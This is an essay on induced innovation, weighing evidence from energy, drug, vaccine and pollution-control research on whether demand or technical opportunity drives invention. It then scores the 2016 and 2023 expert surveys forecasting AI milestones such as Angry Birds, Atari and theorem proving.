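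Salter was right about what firms want, but a rise in the price of one input can still change which research project saves the most. Suppose a factory spends $60 on labour and $40 on fuel for each unit it makes. One project would cut labour by 10%, saving $6, and another would cut fuel by 20%, saving $8, so the factory chooses the fuel project. If wages then rise by half, labour costs $90 and the labour project saves $9, so the factory chooses the labour project instead.

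The switch also depends on what research can achieve. If the first project could cut labour by only 5%, it would save $4.50 after the pay rise, and the factory would stay with the fuel project. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) credits the economist Hans Binswanger with adding this condition to Hicks's theory.

Inventors can make an air conditioner cheaper to buy or cheaper to run. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) describes a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of the models sold by the American retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next ten years, its price barely changed but it became much more efficient. Newell and co-authors attributed this shift to higher energy prices.

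Nathan Rosenberg, a historian of technology, gave a different answer from Salter's in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). Rosenberg thought that a general wish to cut costs gives engineers very little guidance about what to work on, whereas a bottleneck gives them a definite problem. For instance, when toolmakers developed steel that could cut metal much faster, existing lathes were too weak to run at the higher speeds, so engineers redesigned them. Rosenberg's idea of a bottleneck is close to what Hughes later called a reverse salient.

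### Schmookler and his critics

Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared patents with sales and investment in industries such as railways, found that they moved together, and argued that sales mostly drove invention. He titled two chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market."

David Mowery and Rosenberg replied in 1979 by reviewing the studies that economists cited in support of demand pull. They complained that many of these studies used "demand" to mean almost any human need. People have always needed cures and cheap energy, so such needs can't explain why an invention appeared in one decade and not another. A similar objection to the payment view is that its supporters can always find demand after a gap has closed.

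Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand and technical opportunity are each "necessary, but not sufficient" for innovation (quoted in Popp 1998, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*). The developer's rule gives the same result, since *p × V* is zero if either the chance of success or the reward is zero.

### The trouble with sales figures

Industries with large markets produce many inventions, but it is hard to show that the markets caused them. Better products attract more customers, so invention also enlarges markets, as it has for coding agents. A field with promising science may also have both more inventions and higher sales, even if the sales had no effect on the inventors.

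To test whether demand drives invention, economists look for a change in demand that had nothing to do with the technology, such as one caused by a war or an ageing population. They then check whether invention changed more in the affected field than in similar, unaffected fields.

In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), W. Walker Hanlon used the American Civil War to test whether demand steers invention. The war cut British mills off from most of their American cotton, and the main substitute, Indian cotton, was harder to clean and prepare. British inventors responded by patenting many more machines for this work, including gins and carding machines, while patents for other textile machinery saw no comparable rise. The war could hardly have made these machines suddenly easier to invent, so this is good evidence that demand steered the inventors. It helped that they already understood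 machines of this type.

### Energy prices and the supply of ideas

The oil crisis of 1973 provided a similar test. Popp (2002), the published version of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study how inventors responded to energy prices. The response was fast, with American inventors' successful applications for solar energy patents rising from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975 and 367 in 1977.

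Economists measure such responses with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Popp's published estimate is 0.354, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 3.5%. More than half of that increase comes within five years.

However, solar patent applications began to fall while energy prices were still rising. By the time prices peaked in 1981, applications had already dropped to 208. Popp attributes this to inventors having used up the best ideas. Each new patent made it harder to find a further improvement, so the same energy price led to fewer inventions.

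To test this, Popp needed to measure how useful existing knowledge was to inventors. Every patent cites the earlier patents it builds on. If later inventors often cite the solar patents of 1975, those patents were probably useful to them. Popp estimated how likely patents from each year were to be cited, after allowing for their age, the number of later patents and changes in citation habits.

In the working paper *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (1999) calculates that changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge altered patenting by 6.8% in an average year, compared with 3.4% for changes in energy prices. Knowledge had the larger effect partly because its usefulness changed by 26% in an average year, while prices changed by only about 6%.

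Leaving knowledge out of the calculation badly distorts the estimated effect of prices. The working paper gives results with the citation measure, with no measure of knowledge, and with a simple time trend, which assumes that research gets steadily easier or harder. The table adds the effects of the current and previous year's prices.

| Technologies | Elasticity with citation measure | With no measure of knowledge | With a time trend |
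|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 | 0.52 | 1.44 |
| Supplying energy, such as solar power | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.98 |
| Saving energy, such as reusing waste heat | 1.07 | 0.11 | −2.60 |

For energy-saving technologies, an estimate that leaves out existing knowledge suggests that energy prices hardly affect invention. Using a time trend instead gives the absurd result that expensive energy discourages people from inventing ways to save it. The figures for energy supply show that the distortion can also go the other way. The estimates vary too much for their exact values to deserve much trust, but they give strong reason not to measure the effect of demand without also measuring technical opportunity.

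A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI. If spending on a task doubled just as developers ran out of easy improvements, progress would look flat, and the forecaster might decide that money had no effect. If spending doubled just after a new training method arrived, the forecaster might credit the money with gains that came from the method.

The American synthetic fuels programme shows that funding can fail without good ideas. During the energy crisis, the government spent heavily on turning coal into gas and liquid fuel. Patents on coal gasification increased, but Popp's citation measure was low in those years and the programme soon failed. Popp suggests in the 1998 paper that the government was putting more and more money into a technology with limited prospects.

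### Drugs for an ageing population

Companies develop drugs for a particular illness, and economists can estimate how many people will have that illness, which makes the pharmaceutical industry convenient for measuring demand. Acemoglu and Linn begin with a model that combines market size and difficulty in one equation. In simplified form, it is

*new drugs per year = (δ × yearly profit) − r*

Here *δ* (delta) is the number of new drugs that a given amount of research produces, and *r* is the interest rate. Suppose that a billion dollars of research yields 0.1 new drugs on average, the best drug in a category earns a profit of $1 billion a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The model then gives 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 new drugs a year, or one every 20 years.

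If the yearly profit doubles to $2 billion, the figure rises to 0.15, or one new drug about every seven years. It also rises to 0.15 if profit stays the same and research becomes twice as productive. If research were half as productive as at the start, nobody would work on the illness. A count of new drugs therefore can't show by itself whether an illness has a small market or is hard to treat.

Acemoglu and Linn used the baby boom to separate the effect of demand from that of scientific progress. As that generation aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, regardless of what researchers were discovering. They worked out how drug use varied with age, then estimated how population changes between 1970 and 2000 affected the potential market for each of 33 drug categories.

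A 1% increase in the potential market for drugs, driven by population change, led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs and 4% to 6% more drugs with an active ingredient that was new to the United States. Actual sales also rose by about 4% with each 1% increase in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. They measured market size by worldwide sales, and used data on national income and on deaths from each group of diseases to isolate changes in demand. Their elasticity of 0.23 implies that bringing one more new drug to market takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They suggest that the response may be weak because a growing market attracts competitors, which reduces profit margins, or because companies use their best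 ideas first and then face rising costs.

A review by Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, explains part of the disagreement. Drug companies earn higher margins in the United States than elsewhere, so a dollar of American sales should encourage more research than a dollar of worldwide sales. After adjusting for this, the review puts the result from Dubois and colleagues between 0.23 and 0.58, compared with 1 to 1.5 for Acemoglu and Linn. A weakness of the lower estimate is that Dubois and colleagues had only 11 years of sales data, so they had to estimate between 9 and 19 years of each drug's 20-year sales history.

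Filson and colleagues conclude that the long-run elasticity for American revenue is probably between 0.25 and 1.5. All the studies they reviewed found that higher revenue leads to more innovation, but estimates of the size of the effect vary widely.

Revenue depends on the number of customers as well as the price. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied a Chinese policy that cut the prices of new drugs but extended insurance to cover more of them. Compared with vaccines, which the policy didn't affect, drugs gained an extra 0.56 clinical trials per disease per year. A forecaster who considered only the price cuts would have expected fewer trials.

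### If a market doubles

An elasticity of 0.5 doesn't mean that doubling a market produces exactly 50% more inventions, because the percentages compound. If the elasticity *ε* (epsilon) stays constant, doubling the market multiplies the number of inventions by

*2^ε*

Take a category that produces ten new drugs every ten years.

| Elasticity | New drugs per decade after the market doubles | Market growth needed to double the number of drugs |
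|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (Dubois and colleagues, worldwide sales) | 11.7 | 20 times |
| 0.58 (upper end of the same result for US sales) | 14.9 | 3.3 times |
| 1 (proportional response) | 20 | 2 times |
| 1.5 (top of the range in Filson and colleagues) | 28.3 | 1.6 times |

Doubling the market adds fewer than two drugs in ten years at the lowest elasticity and 18 at the highest. A forecaster who knows only that demand matters could therefore be badly wrong about how much invention a new group of customers will prompt.

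The table also assumes that one elasticity holds for changes of any size and over any length of time, and neither assumption is likely to be right. Filson and colleagues describe a simulation in which every country abandons price controls on drugs. The number of research programmes almost triples at first, then settles at about 50% above its original level. Companies realise that the extra research will bring more competition, so they start fewer new projects. A forecaster who projected the first few years forward would overestimate the long-run effect.

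### Vaccine trials and vaccine improvements

More research projects are useful only if some succeed. Amy Finkelstein's study of American vaccine policy lets readers follow the effect of demand from one stage of research to the next.

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the US government created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. The policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing products, and none was a response to a new scientific advance.

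| Vaccine | New clinical trials per year, 1983–1986 | New clinical trials per year, 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Flu | 0 | 3 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Whooping cough | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Polio | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Vaccine research was growing overall in those years, so Finkelstein compared these diseases with 26 others that the policies didn't affect. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials per disease per year to a previous average of about 0.5. Each extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to about six cents of extra annual research spending.

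The same lawsuit fund covered the last four rows of the table, but trials increased sharply in only two. The whooping-cough vaccine, which doctors usually gave with the one for diphtheria and tetanus, had attracted most of the lawsuits, so its makers gained most from the fund. Researchers in Japan had also recently developed a version with fewer side effects. The reward and the technical opportunity were both unusually large, so we can't tell from the table which mattered more.

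New vaccines took much longer to appear than new trials. Finkelstein found no increase in approvals during the first six years of a policy. After that, each affected disease gained 0.3 to 0.4 approvals a year. So a quarter to a third of the extra trials led to an approved product, which is close to the usual success rate for vaccines.

Finkelstein found no clear effect on earlier-stage research, measured by animal tests and patents. The first version of the paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, describes clinical trials as the commercialisation of existing technology. On this reading, larger markets led companies to test ideas they already had but not to produce many new ones. In *Week 3*, a set of lecture slides on demand and innovation, Stein similarly takes the quick response as a sign that companies had a "substantial reservoir" of unused technology.

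Demand may have encouraged basic research without Finkelstein's study detecting it. The data on animal tests were poor, and vaccine researchers patent only a small share of their basic work. The study's central estimate was an extra 0.2 company patents per disease per year, compared with an average of 0.27, but the data were too noisy to distinguish this from no effect.

Many of the extra trials also did little for public health. The existing hepatitis B vaccine worked so well that there was almost nothing to improve, but companies still spent money on rival versions because the market had grown. Finkelstein calls this "business stealing". The flu vaccine had more room for improvement, and the estimated benefits of new research on it were larger than those of vaccinating more people with the old product. A profitable AI market could similarly lead six laboratories to build similar coding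 agents while a harder, related gap stays open.

### Getting what the customer rewards

In pollution control, inventors solved exactly the problem they had a reason to solve. Before 1990, most new American coal power stations had to install equipment that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Removing more earned the stations nothing. In *Lessons From Patents*, Popp reports that inventors made the equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur.

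A 1990 law replaced this requirement with tradable permits, so a power station could save money by cutting its emissions further. Inventors then filed fewer patents on equipment for removing sulphur, but their inventions removed more of it. In 1995 alone, power stations installed 11 new units that removed at least 95% of the sulphur. Someone who only counted patents would have thought progress had slowed.

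Sometimes demand has no visible effect on invention. In *Induced Innovation and Technology Trajectory* (2013), Seth Werfel and Adam Jaffe studied products that help people stop smoking. Higher cigarette taxes and bans on smoking in public places give smokers more reason to quit, so they should enlarge the market for these products, but the study found no clear increase in patents in response. Perhaps the taxes and bans changed demand too little for inventors to notice. It's also possible that researchers had few good ideas for treating addiction, in which case a larger market would have done little to increase patents.

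That result is unusual. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 200 papers on low-carbon and energy-saving technology. With few exceptions, higher energy prices, carbon prices and policies that created new markets increased patenting. For almost every technology studied, costs also fell as companies built more of it. By 2017, solar panels were cheaper than experts had predicted they would be in 2030.

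The review by Grubb and colleagues is good evidence that demand affects invention, but it can't show whether demand matters more than new knowledge. They left out studies that looked only at publicly funded research, and they didn't try to compare the two influences. They also note that papers on patents usually don't check whether the inventions lowered costs, and papers on costs usually don't test what caused them to fall.

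Farming gives a rare estimate of how much of a problem induced innovation solved. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry studied American crops that suffered from rising temperatures. As Stein summarises their results, breeders responded to demand by developing more new varieties of the crops that extreme heat affected most, but the new technology prevented only about 20% of the damage that climate change would otherwise have done to the value of farmland.

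### From attempts to solutions

The difference between more attempts and a solved problem becomes clearer with some invented numbers. Suppose four companies each make one attempt a year to close a gap. Demand doubles, the response is proportional, and there are now eight attempts. If each has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

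| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a solution from four attempts | From eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

Doubling demand makes the largest difference to problems of medium difficulty. An easy gap would probably have closed within the year anyway, and a very hard one will almost certainly stay open. Even the middle row may be too optimistic, because companies often use similar methods, and all eight attempts may fail if they depend on the same missing idea.

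Differences in difficulty could reconcile some of the evidence. Hanlon's inventors were adapting familiar machines, and Finkelstein's companies had vaccines almost ready to test, so extra demand could have a large effect. Chemists trying to make cheap gas from coal had worse prospects, and a great deal of money did not improve them.

### Government contracts and facial recognition in China

There is also some direct evidence from AI. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that sold facial recognition software to local police. A contract brought in revenue, but it could also give the company access to surveillance video that it could use to train its software.

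Beraja and co-authors compared companies that won police contracts in places with many cameras to companies that won them in places with few. The first group, which got more data, went on to produce substantially more software for customers outside government. Since both groups had won police contracts, the extra software seems to have come largely from the data.

In the developer's rule, these contracts raised *V* and reduced *C* at the same time. A hospital that pays for an AI system and supplies records to train it does the same. Such customers make demand harder to separate from difficulty, because they provide part of the solution along with the money.

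*AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion paper by Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Andrew Kao, found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest. The companies that won the contracts then produced more software for both government and commercial customers. Protests don't make image recognition easier, so this is closer to a test of demand alone, although the contracts may again have supplied data.

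Both papers count new software products. A company can release many products with the same underlying ability, so the count doesn't measure how much better the software became at recognising faces. The companies were also working on a problem deep learning had already made tractable. The results are therefore good evidence that customers can speed up AI development once a method exists, but they show little about whether customers can get a missing method invented.

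### Applying the older evidence to AI

AI developers can probably respond to demand faster than most of the inventors in these studies. Drug companies usually need 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, while an AI laboratory can buy training tasks and use them within months. An AI laboratory can also move between fields more easily. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) found that energy inventors are so specialised that very few hold patents in both clean and dirty technology. An AI laboratory can use the same model and training method for law and accounting.

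AI laboratories have to choose between tasks more often than drug companies do. Finkelstein argues that new vaccine trials mainly needed money, which the drug industry had plenty of, and found no sign that the trials displaced research on other diseases. AI laboratories, however, have limited computing power. If demand for coding agents doubles, a laboratory may take computing power away from robotics or scientific research, so some gaps in those areas could take longer to close.

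Spillover between tasks makes the effect of demand harder to measure in AI than in vaccines. Research on a flu vaccine probably does little for a malaria vaccine, so one disease can serve as a comparison for the other. In AI, profitable and unprofitable tasks might improve together, so comparing them would suggest that demand had little effect even if it had caused all the progress.

The elasticities from drugs and energy can't simply be applied to AI, but Popp's method of measuring demand and existing knowledge together can. Popp had to infer the state of knowledge from patent citations, whereas AI forecasters can test how often current models succeed at a task. If a model already succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work, a new group of paying customers could do a lot to close the capability gap. If it has never succeeded in thousands of attempts, the customers' money may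 achieve little, as the American government's spending on coal gasification did.

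## How expert forecasts of AI milestones turned out

In 2016, AI researchers forecast how soon AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Enough time has passed to see which capability gaps closed earlier or later than they expected, and whether commercial demand explains the errors.

### A survey that left incentives out

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each person judged only a few tasks, so some forecasts rest on as few as 24 answers. Half the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

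The exact questions are in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were told to ignore "the question of whether they would choose to".

These were therefore feasibility forecasts. In terms of the developer's rule, they cover the cost of an attempt and its chance of success, but not the value of succeeding. An arrival forecast predicts when somebody will actually do the task, so it also has to include the incentive. If a task becomes feasible but nobody does it, a feasibility forecast can be right while an arrival forecast with the same date is wrong.

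So an undone task counts against a feasibility forecast only to the extent that somebody tried it. Respondents gave a 90% chance that a program could beat the best human players at the game Angry Birds within six years. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that a rich laboratory would seriously try, and that trying always works if the task is feasible. The chance of finding the task undone after six years is then 91%, made up of 10% because it isn't feasible and 81% because it is feasible but nobody tried. The chance that it was feasible all along is

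*0.81 ÷ 0.91 = 89%*

which is hardly lower than the original 90%. For folding laundry, respondents gave a 50% chance within five and a half years. If the chance of a serious attempt was 90%, finding that task undone cuts the chance that it was feasible from 50% to 9%.

Respondents may not have ignored incentives completely. They expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 45 years, but the automation of every occupation to take 122 years, although the two are nearly the same thing. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the same discrepancy in a later survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One explanation they consider is that people asked about occupations were thinking of when employers would adopt AI, despite the instructions.

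### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks (90% confidence interval 7 to 15) and that the experts had expected about 9.

Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI could win the World Series of Poker by then. Levermore counted that task as done, so its squared difference was only 0.01. The experts had given a 10% chance that AI could write simple Python code, which also happened, so its squared difference was 0.81.

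| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| The experts' dates, shuffled once among the tasks | 0.31 |

The experts judged the overall pace of progress well, since moving all their dates earlier or later makes their score worse. Levermore also took the poor result of the shuffle as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest.

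That evidence is weaker than it looks, because he shuffled the dates only once. Based on the figures in his table, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. Giving every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Choosing exactly 31% would have required knowing the final total, but the experts' own total was close. The experts seem to have been much better at predicting how many tasks AI would do than at predicting which ones.

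Levermore's method is a little unfair to the experts. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, so phone banking counted as a 10% forecast even though the experts gave it a 50% chance by a date only six months after his cut-off. He also counted a task as done only if someone had publicly done it, although the experts were forecasting when it would become feasible.

Levermore found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics had progressed more slowly.

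### The ten-year forecasts

Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates estimated how likely tasks were to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026. Their median probabilities add up to an expected total of about 13 feasible tasks. Later results are relevant to eight of the 22 tasks that Levermore had marked as undone.

| Task | Median chance within ten years | Position in December 2026 |
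|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | Not shown |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | Not done: robots are reliable but slow |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Done for the 57 games in the usual test |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 50% | Probably done |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 25% | Done for small puzzle games |
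| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high mark | 25% | Probably done |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 5% | Feasible |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | Largely done |

The verdicts on translation and essays are judgements based on what current chatbots do every day, not on formal tests. The Putnam verdict is an inference. The competition's problems are hard for students but have known solutions, so a laboratory whose model can solve a Millennium Prize problem could surely match the best entrants if it chose to. The theorem task required AI to come up with theorems as well as prove them, and the ability to come up with them is harder to establish.

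Counting these tasks brings the total to about 14 or 15. Levermore's verdicts on the other 14 are almost four years old, and some, such as those on reading aloud and imitating a pop star, are probably out of date too. The experts again predicted a total that was about right or slightly low, but they got the order badly wrong. They considered Angry Birds the most likely of all 32 tasks, and the two mathematics tasks less likely than any other except writing a bestseller.

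AI progress in programming exceeded their expectations by almost as much. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2026 AI could write a simple sorting program from a specification and examples. In the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a programming competition, an OpenAI system beat all 12 human finalists and solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the humans could solve (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

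### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at towers and wins a level by destroying all the pigs the towers protect. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players within four years. Of the 32 tasks, only poker had an earlier predicted date.

The forecasters could refer to an annual Angry Birds contest that AI researchers had held since 2012. In the first year, 16 entrants had five weeks to build a program, and human players easily beat the programs. The contest's organiser, Jochen Renz, compared the game with chess and said "in Angry Birds you have no idea what will happen" (quoted in The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*).

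*AI Birds* (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023) explains that each program in the final usually has 20 minutes to solve eight levels it has never seen. The program receives only screenshots, as a person would, and has to estimate the game's physics from what happens. Even a small error in locating the slingshot can ruin a shot, and it is almost impossible to predict exactly how a tower will collapse.

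A program can also lose some levels by taking the obvious shot. In one, the player has a blue bird followed by a yellow one. The yellow bird can smash through two wooden pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one pillar, and breaking it brings down stones and makes the level impossible to win. The player has to waste the blue bird, for example by firing it over the structure.

Few entrants had much money. The third-placed team in 2013 won $500, and BamBirds, a three-time winner from the University of Bamberg, was built largely by students. Eagle's Wing won in 2017 and again in 2018 "without any changes", according to the University of Bamberg's *Explore projects*. The 2021 winner was a copy of an older version of BamBirds. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions* credits Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University with finding and fixing a weakness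 in that older version. Wolter and colleagues describe the change as a setting that favoured more exploration. In a contest with strong incentives, an unchanged program would be unlikely to win two years in a row.

Machine learning did poorly. The program in *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019), which learned by trial and error, solved three of eight levels and scored 185,869 points, against 405,260 for the leader. One problem was that it had too little practice, learning from about 115,000 game situations, whereas DeepMind's AlphaGo had played around a hundred million games of Go against itself. The contest's version of Angry Birds runs only in real time, so at two minutes per level, a hundred million attempts would take one copy of the game about 380 years.

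*Hi-Phy* (2021) reported that people had won the match held after every Angry Birds AI contest up to then. Wolter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that programs still hadn't beaten even average players, and they doubted this would change soon. They gave the program BamBirds five minutes on each of 131 contest levels, and it failed 32 of them.

General-purpose models have since come closer. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gave models screenshots of 34 levels and had them choose an angle and a power for each shot. The best model solved 41% of the levels, compared with 65% for human non-experts. It had no special training for the game, and the models tested, such as Claude 4 Opus and o3, are now several generations old. A current model might do much better, but the survey's standard is the best human players.

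The record suggests that Angry Birds is harder than the experts thought, but it doesn't refute their forecast. A well-funded laboratory could have built a fast copy of the game, run it on thousands of machines and trained a program on billions of shots. The contest shows what students can do in their spare time, which is weak evidence of what such a laboratory could have done by 2020.

### Games that attracted more effort

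In 2020, Agent57, a system from the well-funded laboratory DeepMind, beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the standard test, six years before the date by which the experts had given even odds of success. They had rated this task much harder than Angry Birds. Neither task had much commercial value, and a computer could score both automatically. Greater effort on Atari may explain why that gap closed first, but researchers could also run Atari games much faster than real time, which made practice quicker.

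The Atari result also shows how subjective the scoring is. Levermore marked the task as undone in 2023, and the survey did say "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds. But respondents may well have been thinking only of the standard test. The researchers who compiled that test picked 50 of its games at random from a longer list, so a program that can play all of those could probably learn the others.

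Stratego, which wasn't in the survey, is another game with few paying customers. Each player's pieces are hidden from the other, so a program can't simply search through all possible moves. DeepMind introduced a Stratego program in 2022. Four years later, a program built by researchers from four American universities beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to one with four draws. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes the program's success mainly to a second neural network that guessed the identities of the hidden pieces. The researchers had a small budget, so low demand doesn't stop a gap from closing once a good idea has made it cheap to close.

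Playing a random new game is the task most like the ARC puzzles, whose prizes have grown. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a $20,000 contest in 2020 drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the first set of puzzles. In 2024, more than $1 million in prizes drew 1,430 teams, and the best method reached 53.5%. A prize fund more than 50 times as large attracted only 57% more teams. The score rose because entrants had switched from searching through hand-made programs to deep learning, especially models that kept training during the test.

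ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that the best entry in a summer 2025 contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games scored 12.58%. GPT-6.2 achieved a perfect score 15 months later. ARC Prize also reports that one prize-winning team in 2026 attributed its gains to better base models and found that hand-crafted tools made its system worse. This fits the general-progress view better than the payment view, since the team relied on models that others had built for other purposes.

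These puzzles are still much simpler than many commercial games. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that the bot has repeatedly beaten the hardest difficulty of the card game Balatro. But neither result shows that a model can learn any difficult, fast-moving game in ten minutes.

### Does demand explain the errors?

The experts clearly misjudged the timing of at least 12 tasks. Levermore counted six as done well before the date by which the experts gave them even odds, and the two mathematics tasks have since been done well ahead of theirs. Four others were still not done in 2023, after their dates had passed. The table compares these errors with rough ratings of demand and checkability. "Demand" means commercial demand for the broader skill, so the Python task is rated by the demand for programming.

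| Task | Years to even odds | Error | High demand? | Easy to check? | Mainly language, code or mathematics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 10 | Early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | Early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | Early | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 10 | Early | Yes | No | Yes |
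| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 10 | Early | No | Yes | No |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 10 | Early | No | No | Yes |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | Early | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | Early | No | Yes | Yes |
| Win at Angry Birds | 4 | Late | No | Yes | No |
| Win at StarCraft II | 5 | Late | No | Yes | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | Late | No | Yes | No |
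| Fold laundry | 5.5 | Late | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Errors matched** | | | **7 of 12** | **5 of 12** | **11 of 12** |

A prediction counts as a match if a "yes" milestone arrived early or a "no" milestone arrived late. Demand predicts the outcomes only slightly better than chance. It matches for the games and for the questions people already put to search engines, but not for mathematics or laundry. A supporter of the payment view could count prestige as well as revenue, which would explain the mathematics. But StarCraft II was also a prestigious target for AI laboratories, so the number of matches would rise only to eight.

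Checkability is a worse predictor because all four late tasks are easy to score. Easy scoring didn't make up for the shortage of readily available practice in Angry Birds or of suitable training data for robots.

The last column fits best, but the comparison is biased in its favor because Levermore noticed the pattern after seeing the first ten results. Only the two mathematics tasks test the pattern on new results, and they support it. The column also describes the tasks that benefited most from large language models, which hardly anyone foresaw in 2016, and the experts could rate difficulty only for the methods they knew.

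This comparison can't test the experts' difficulty ratings, because it includes only their mistakes. Across all 32 tasks, the ratings were somewhat informative. By February 2023, AI had done four of the nine tasks that the experts gave even odds of being done within six years, six of the 19 they gave even odds in seven to ten years, and none of the four they thought would take longer. Two of those four were the mathematics tasks, so this modest pattern has since weakened.

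With only 12 tasks, changing one or two ratings could change the ranking of demand and checkability. For example, a rater who thinks film studios would pay well for new camera angles would give demand eight matches. If Angry Birds and the quick Atari task were feasible by 2021, the forecasts for two of the four late tasks were correct about feasibility, but nobody had enough reason to do the tasks. The payment view may explain why some feasible tasks remained undone, though it doesn't explain the surprising successes in mathematics.

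The respondents themselves thought that money mattered. Asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half the funding, the median answer was 40% less. If progress responds to funding with a constant elasticity *ε*, then

*0.5^ε = 0.6*

which gives an *ε* of about 0.74, well within the range that economists have found for drugs. But this is an opinion about AI as a whole. Doubling the budget for everything needn't affect which gap closes first. The median respondents also thought that half as much progress in algorithms would have cost more, at 50%.

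### The 2023 survey

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers. The survey used the same definition of a feasible task, and each of the 39 tasks received about 250 estimates. ChatGPT had come out since the previous survey in 2022, but the forecasts for individual tasks changed surprisingly little. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for the other 11, and the average date moved by one year.

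The researchers put even odds on most tasks within ten years, which tells a forecaster little about their order. They expected these six to take longer:

| Task | Years to even odds, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
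| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

In 2023, researchers forecast that AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis without further human input. The proof came in 2026, though it isn't an exact match because Alpöge worked with Claude on it. Even so, the researchers were wrong by more than 20 years about what AI could contribute to such a problem. The much larger sample didn't help, probably because most of them were reasoning from the same experience of the same models.

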